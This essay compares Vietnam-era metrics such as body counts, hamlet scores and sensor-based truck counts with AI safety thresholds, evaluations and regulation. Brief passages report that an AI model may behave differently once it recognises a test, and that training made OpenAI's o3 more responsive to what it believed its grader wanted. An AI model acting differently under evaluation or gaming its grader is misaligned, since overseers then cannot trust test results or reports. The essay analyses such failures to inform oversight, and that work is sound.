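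He suggests that AI companies pay for a $250 million endowment, with no seats on the board and no say over the research. Spending $12 million a year would use 4.8 percent of the endowment. If the investments earned only 3 percent after inflation, the institute could spend $7.5 million a year without shrinking the fund. The cost is still tiny for the companies, and they would have much less influence than they would through annual grants because they could never take the money back.

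Wallsten notes RAND's lack of democratic oversight and cites a history that blames its faith in rational behaviour for serious mistakes in Vietnam. That history is too critical of quantitative analysis in general, because the Pentagon's own Systems Analysis office warned in 1967 that the Army's attrition strategy could not succeed. But the warning changed little, which should worry anyone who plans to improve policy by publishing good research. Wallsten proposes a fair test for the institute, which its founders should redesign or close if it has not informed a single decision in government or business after five years.

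His assumption that the scholars would not need access to companies' models or data looks doubtful. He reasons that the strategists who developed deterrence theory did not need enriched uranium, but they did need facts about weapons, and Enthoven's analysts needed intelligence data to check the services' claims. METR found that much of the best evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research was confidential. An institute without access could study the wording of a safety framework but would struggle to tell whether a company had applied it honestly.

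Wallsten raises other objections himself. Governments might do better to adapt institutions that already oversee aviation or shipping. AI might also be too varied for one strategic theory, so rules may have to develop piece by piece, as they did for the internet. He replies that if he is wrong, the institute would cost about $12 million a year, while lacking research that turns out to be needed could cost far more. This supports starting the institute, but a regulator who must decide about a model next spring cannot wait for its results.

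### Limits on deaths per year

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call for stricter numerical thresholds, whereas the proposals so far add judgement to them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and they are mainly concerned with AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They argue that nobody can call a system safe until society has decided how much risk it will accept, and that AI companies have set their own limits in the absence of such a decision.

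Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power. Starr suggested that the risk from a nuclear plant should never exceed about 10<sup>-4</sup> deaths per person per year, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He proposed that designers aim for 10<sup>-8</sup>, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. If all 340 million people in a country were exposed, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the design target 3.4.

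Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing risk. *Individual risk*, in the modern sense, is one person's chance of dying in a year, and *societal risk* is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A machine that kills one person every year causes the same number of deaths on average as a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a thousand people, but many people would want a much stricter limit on the second. A regulator would have to decide whether to set stricter limits on such risks for AI, where the worst fears concern rare disasters.

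Starr argues that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave the public's representatives to decide what is acceptable. Assured destruction nearly reversed these roles, since McNamara and his staff chose the percentages and Congress went along with them. AI companies now similarly write their own capability thresholds. This argument is the most convincing part of the paper, and it applies even if a numerical limit proves impractical. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) but dropped the rigour behind them.

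In practice, it is difficult to show that an AI system meets such a limit. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below a limit *L*, a tester needs about 3/*L* uses without a failure.

| Maximum failure rate | Uses without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
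| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. Nuclear engineers can avoid some testing by studying pumps and valves separately and calculating how a reactor might fail. Developers do not yet understand the parts of a language model well enough to do the same, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed. A company required to state the risk of an AI-assisted attack to the nearest ten-thousandth could easily produce a figure that, like a firepower score, is precise but based on guesses.

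A numerical limit is much more practical for a narrower system, such as software that controls a valve or identifies aircraft, because engineers can define a failure and count it. Khlaaf and Myers West would keep a general-purpose model out of such a job unless its developer could show that it met the limit. This could mean giving up some useful systems, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use them.

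### When nobody has to act

Critics of flexible rules worry that companies and officials will use their discretion to avoid expensive decisions. Wallsten points to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its fixed commitment on safeguards. He also cites an analysis that found OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the chief executive to override a safety decision. The federal agencies that chose goals they could easily meet also had wide discretion.

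OpenAI still wants thresholds, and wants its rivals to share them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post calling for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a shared rule would spread that burden across the industry. But the company did not specify the exact level, and no developer can be in breach until someone does.

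A rule can leave the assessment to judgement and still specify what happens if nobody reaches a decision. A sunset clause, for example, ends a test's approval unless someone renews it. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run should not continue until the safety documents exist. The White House agreement has no such default, so a company whose auditor never reports can continue as before.

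Defaults also have drawbacks. If training stops until a reviewer approves the safety case, work on a harmless model may be delayed for weeks, and everyone at the company will want the reviewer to approve. A reviewer whose pay and promotion depend on that company will find it hard to refuse.

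## What the cases share and where they differ

Army officers in Vietnam were in a similar position to a reviewer who depends on the company being reviewed, because their promotions depended on superiors who wanted high body counts. The table compares who supplied the number in each case and what depended on it.

| Case | Who produces the number | Whom or what it judges | What it leads to | Who can challenge it | What happened |
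|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile forces | McNamara's analysts and the armed services | Proposed weapons | Advice to the Secretary | Each side, using its own figures | McNamara bought far fewer missiles than the services wanted |
| Body count | Combat units | Their officers | Promotions and decorations | Pentagon analysts with no say over tactics | Officers inflated counts, and attrition failed |
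| Hamlet scores | District advisers, later with a computer | Hamlets | A higher chance of bombing | Few people, since the formula was secret | Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong |
| Civilian program budgets | Agency analysts | Agency programs | Budget requests, in theory | The Budget Bureau | Three of 16 agencies made substantial progress |
| Training compute | AI developers | Their models | Legal duties | Regulators, who cannot verify the figure | The EU's threshold covers more models each year but misses efficient ones |
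| Chip export limits | Chip makers | Their chips | A licence requirement | The Commerce Department | Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits |
| Capability thresholds | AI developers | Their own models | Safeguards the developer has chosen | Outside evaluators, if the developer lets them in | Anthropic added safeguards, then made the strongest ones optional |
| Benchmark scores | Developers and academics | Models | Publicity and regulators' attention | Anyone who can rerun the test | Leaked answers, broken tasks and selective reporting |

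In most of these cases, the people who produce the number work for the organisation it is used to judge. The hamlet scores are the main exception. Few commanders used them to judge advisers, who seem to have filled in the forms fairly honestly. The damage came from what planners did with the results.

### A headquarters and its commanders

Economists describe this kind of relationship with principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as a headquarters, relies on an agent, such as a field commander, who may have different aims. *Performance measurement in military operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) models a wartime principal that has to choose among imperfect metrics while uncertain about what kind of agent it has and the environment in which the agent is operating. The metric has to inform the principal and also give the agent a reason to act well, and a metric that does one well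 may do the other badly. Blanken and Lepore work out when the two uncertainties will lead the principal to choose a metric that makes the agent behave pathologically.

A much cruder example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A headquarters doesn't know whether the enemy in a district fights in regular units, which its troops should attack, or as guerrillas, against whom they would do more good by guarding villages. It also doesn't know whether the local commander, who can see which kind of enemy he faces, will follow his own judgement or chase promotion. It decides to promote commanders who report high body counts.

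| | Enemy fights in regular units | Enemy fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Commander follows his judgement | Attacks, high count | Guards villages, low count |
| Commander chases promotion | Attacks, high count | Attacks, high count |

In the bottom right cell, the reward has distorted the commander's behaviour. His villages are unguarded, and some of the dead are probably farmers. But the headquarters sees only a high count, and three of the four cells produce one. If all four are equally likely, a high count means success only two times in three. A headquarters that trusts all its commanders will treat any high count as proof of success.

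The headquarters is more likely to make this mistake when it is confident about what kind of war it is fighting. If it puts the chance that it faces regular units at 90 percent, it will calculate that a high count means success about 95 percent of the time, and the reward will look like a low-risk way to motivate timid officers. If most of the enemy are guerrillas, the reward does far more harm than the headquarters expects, and it takes the high counts as evidence that the war is going well.

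The body count fits this pattern closely. The Pentagon's weapons analysts had an easier task because they knew which way the services were biased and could make their own estimates. With the hamlet scores, the uncertainty that mattered was about the environment, since planners did not know what bombing would do to a village. In the civilian agencies, little depended on the program memoranda, so they gave officials little information or incentive.

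Blanken and Lepore wrote about armies, so applying their model to AI is an inference. The model fits the chip limits well. The government knew that Nvidia wanted to sell chips but misjudged how much a slower link would hamper training. The model fits capability thresholds less well, because a developer both chooses the metric and is judged by it. The public bears much of the risk but neither chooses the metric nor is judged by it.

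The direction of an AI developer's bias is also harder to predict. A battalion commander always wanted a higher count. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that AI companies can gain from alarming test results, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. But an alarming result can oblige a company to pay for safeguards. An official who knew that every developer understated its models' abilities could adjust the scores upwards. But if a company exaggerates one result to impress investors and plays down another to avoid a delay, no single correction will work.

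The model also assumes that the principal wants to know the truth. *Substitute for Victory*, Larsen's thesis on performance measurement in war, argues that political leaders used performance figures to show the media and the public that a war was going well, and that military commands used them partly to keep politicians from interfering. General Westmoreland fits this account better than he fits the model. A better metric would not have helped him, because his own staff had already given him a better, higher estimate of enemy strength, and he blocked it because he did not want to publish it.

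### Information and automatic triggers

One possible lesson is that numbers work better as information than as automatic triggers. The chip limits support this, since Nvidia would have had much less reason to slow the links on its chips if officials had judged each chip as a whole. Anthropic's experience also supports it. Under the company's original framework, reaching the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic rewrote the framework partly because these requirements gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached the thresholds.

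The body count fits this lesson poorly because it never triggered anything automatically. It still did more harm than any fixed limit in the table, because officers' careers depended on it.

Anthropic's biological threshold is awkward for the opposite reason, because its trigger did some good. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such frameworks and led the 2026 rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has said a model would be unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready. Karnofsky thought this could work even if the promise was not ironclad, as long as breaking it would be embarrassing.

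Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this part of the plan had worked. To meet its own standard, it had developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. This was a self-assessment, but Anthropic did put the filters into use, and some other companies adopted similar ones. Without the threshold, a worrying test result might only have led to another test. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still calls predefined thresholds an essential part of any safety framework.

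The incentives of the people who supply a number seem to matter more than whether the response to it is automatic. A trigger can work well if the response is not too burdensome and the people near the threshold cannot easily change the number without changing what it measures.

### Challenges that leaders can ignore

The Air Force's campaign against trucks in Laos shows what can go wrong when leaders don't act on a challenge to their figures. Kevin Baker, a historian of computing, describes it in *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay about the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. In the late 1960s, an operation called Igloo White scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the South. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The program cost about a billion dollars a year.

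The sensors could detect vibrations but could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines, herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. When reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks, Air Force personnel invented a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" to explain where they had gone. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in North Vietnam.

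Baker concludes that nobody outside the program had the standing to challenge its figures, but the CIA did challenge them, with a simple and devastating argument. The problem seems to have been that the Air Force could carry on anyway, just as the Army's commanders could carry on with the strategy of attrition after the Systems Analysis office had refuted the case for it.

Baker also gives an example of a challenge that worked. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British officers led some of the shifts at the allied air operations centre. They worked under stricter rules and often delayed strikes to reconsider the risks. A study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. The British shifts may have handled different targets, which would weaken the comparison. But unlike the CIA in Laos, these officers could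 stop a strike themselves.

A challenge also takes time. By 2024 the Army wanted to use Maven to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour with a team that had numbered 20 soldiers in exercises. With a team that size, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision, which is too short to check whether a building's database entry is still correct.

Reviewers also need their own evidence. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after several reviews of the target failed to catch the error. Each review relied on the one before, and all depended on a military database that lacked the embassy's new address. Similarly, five experts who read the same company-written risk report may provide little more protection than one. Anthropic says wider outside review isn't feasible yet because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to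 work with such organisations would help create them.

Precision can support independent challenge. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites AI companies to put numbers on their belief that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, so that others can criticise those numbers. MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to end in disaster, predicts that the numbers would be poorly justified, but the request is reasonable even for people who disagree with that prediction. Outsiders can do little with a statement that a risk is low, but they can check a stated probability and the assumptions behind it, as the 1963 critic checked the Pentagon's worst case.

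### One method for everyone

President Johnson's order to the civilian agencies is the clearest support for the idea that a method that works in one field will fail if imposed everywhere at once. Two RAND analysts saw the difficulty while the order was still in force. One of them, James Schlesinger, later Secretary of Defense, warned that the Pentagon's experience might be "a rather inexact model" for more politicised civilian programs. But in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he still expected the method to change how agencies saw their problems, by moving arguments from ideology towards calculation.

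Edward Quade, an editor of RAND's handbook, was more specific about what would have to change. Quade (1969), in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, wanted analysts to adapt to politics and to authority spread among many people. He also wanted them to accept cruder tools where equations would not work, such as repeated questionnaires that pool experts' opinions. He thought officials had to build analysis into policymaking so that they would automatically give its recommendations serious consideration. The government had already dropped the civilian system when Quade (1972), in *Analysis for Public Policy Decisions*, repeated that public analysis had to differ from the Pentagon's practice.

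Safety frameworks are a partial counterexample. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. They adopted the idea quickly, and for most of that time no law required it. The companies also had much more in common with one another than the space agency had with the Department of Agriculture. But the agencies also produced their program memoranda on schedule, so a published framework doesn't show that a company has changed how it works.

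This lesson is also hard to apply to regulation. Wildavsky's plan to send small teams of analysts to agencies that could use them made sense inside a government, because an uninterested agency lost little by staying out. An AI law that applied only to willing companies would put careful companies at a disadvantage and miss the ones most likely to cut corners. A regulator could still follow Quade's advice by giving every developer the same duty but accepting different kinds of evidence that they had met it. A chatbot and software for designing proteins, for example, probably need different tests.

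### Good data and bad theories

Pimentel (2025) writes in *How data wrecked American warfare* that in Vietnam "even accurate metrics proved irrelevant", because body counts could not measure the enemy's resilience and bomb tonnage could not measure political effects. The failure of attrition and the evidence that bombing hamlets strengthened the Viet Cong both support this. Pimentel sees the same faith in numbers in school testing, carbon targets and the Trump administration's tariffs. The essay does not discuss AI regulation, so extending its argument to safety tests is an inference.

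Pimentel recommends better judgement, which he associates with realist thinkers such as Hans Morgenthau and Henry Kissinger. But experienced soldiers had judged attrition to be the right strategy, and some of the best early evidence against it came from analysts who counted how fights began. Data also revealed the effect of the bombing, but only decades later. Accurate data could not make either theory work, but they could show that it was wrong if someone collected figures that might contradict it.

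Anthropic's original framework also depended on a theory, which was that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous threshold would, the company hoped, persuade other companies and governments to act. In its February assessment, Anthropic conceded that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. This uncertainty, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", made it hard to persuade others.

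Anthropic lacked evidence connecting a test score to what an attacker could do with the model. More precise scores on the same tests, or more multiple-choice questions, would not have supplied it. The laboratory trial with novices was small and soon out of date, but it tested that connection directly.

Some theories concern what a system is for. In *Artificial Reason*, a panel transcript published by Boston Review, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht said that the logic of military planning had hardly changed since Vietnam, although the technology had. Baker, another panelist, pointed out that modern systems often hit exactly the target someone requested. That precision does not answer the political question of whether anyone should have chosen the target. Both were talking about war, but a regulator faces a similar gap if a test accurately shows that a model refuses certain requests and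 nobody has established that those requests are the dangerous ones.

### How far the comparison goes

People have compared AI with nuclear weapons much more often than with program budgeting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews those comparisons and finds that history can be useful even when it does not supply a policy to copy. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, has served as a warning against agreements that lock in one country's technological lead. A warning requires some resemblance between the cases, but much less than a policy template does. By that standard, AI regulators can reasonably treat PPBS as a warning about empty paperwork, but the resemblance is too weak to guide how they license a model.

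Khlaaf and Myers West are even more selective. They reject the parallel between AI and the nuclear arms race, partly because they see AI as a tool for automating work or supporting decisions rather than a weapon in itself. Yet they want to bring back the methods that nuclear engineers used to decide how much risk was acceptable.

The review also cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) about learning from a single historical case. Having four historical cases only partly addresses this concern, because they all come from one government in roughly one decade, two come from the same war, and McNamara had a part in most of them. Any agreement among them may reflect something particular to that time and those people. The AI cases are unfinished, and nobody knows whether the thresholds will prevent a disaster.

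The purpose of the numbers differs too. McNamara could read an analysis and buy fewer missiles without proving to a court that he was right. A regulator that restricts a private company's product may have to defend its decision in court, and the company needs to know beforehand what the rule requires. Baker cites the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that organisations adopt numerical rules because they are easier to defend than judgement, even when they are no more accurate. Such rules can be a way for a budget office to avoid responsibility, but they are valuable in regulation because a published threshold protects companies from arbitrary treatment. The case against fixed triggers is therefore weaker for AI law than it would seem from the Vietnam record alone.

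AI regulators also have an advantage over the advisers in Vietnam because they can repeat a test. An evaluator can ask a model the same question a thousand times, change one word and try again, or give the model to a second team. The advisers could not rerun a month in a hamlet without the bombing. But this advantage is greatest before a company releases a model. Afterwards, millions of people use it in different ways, and conditions vary from one use to the next, somewhat as they did between villages. The essay by Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI after release were still underdeveloped.

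Companies may also replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. By contrast, the Pentagon planned forces five years ahead, and the hamlet scoring system went more than two years before its first major redesign. Gasser and co-authors point to one way of writing rules for a product that keeps changing. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that states in advance which changes may be made to the system and how they will be validated. This suits a device with a narrow purpose. Developers of general-purpose models would find it much harder to write such a plan, because their models sometimes gain abilities they did not expect.

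Another difference is that an AI model can react to being tested, although Igloo White comes closer to this than program budgeting does. The North Vietnamese worked out what the sensors detected and produced those signals to fool them, but this required people to understand the system, think of a trick and carry it out. Gasser and co-authors argue that an AI model can adapt without any human doing this, because developers train models against measures of performance. They exaggerate when they write that benchmarks feed directly into a model's rewards, since developers often try to keep test questions out of training. But the experiments with OpenAI's o3 support their basic concern, because training made the model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted.

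The cases may differ most in the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an agency spends $1 million on a training program that is worth $2 million if it works, the chance of success must be above 50 percent to justify the spending. A developer can justify spending $10 million on filters to prevent a $10 billion disaster if the chance of disaster is just above 1 in 1,000. Anthropic could therefore reasonably act on a doubtful test result that would have been a poor basis for an ordinary budget decision.

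The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. The filters would be worth buying to prevent a loss of $10 trillion even if its probability were one in a million, and nobody can estimate such a probability for AI with any confidence. In 1963 the Pentagon's planners similarly based a missile force on a worst case without asking how likely it was. Fear of a very large loss does not always favour caution, either. Khlaaf and Myers West object that people use the fear of losing an AI race with China to excuse weaker safety standards for military systems.
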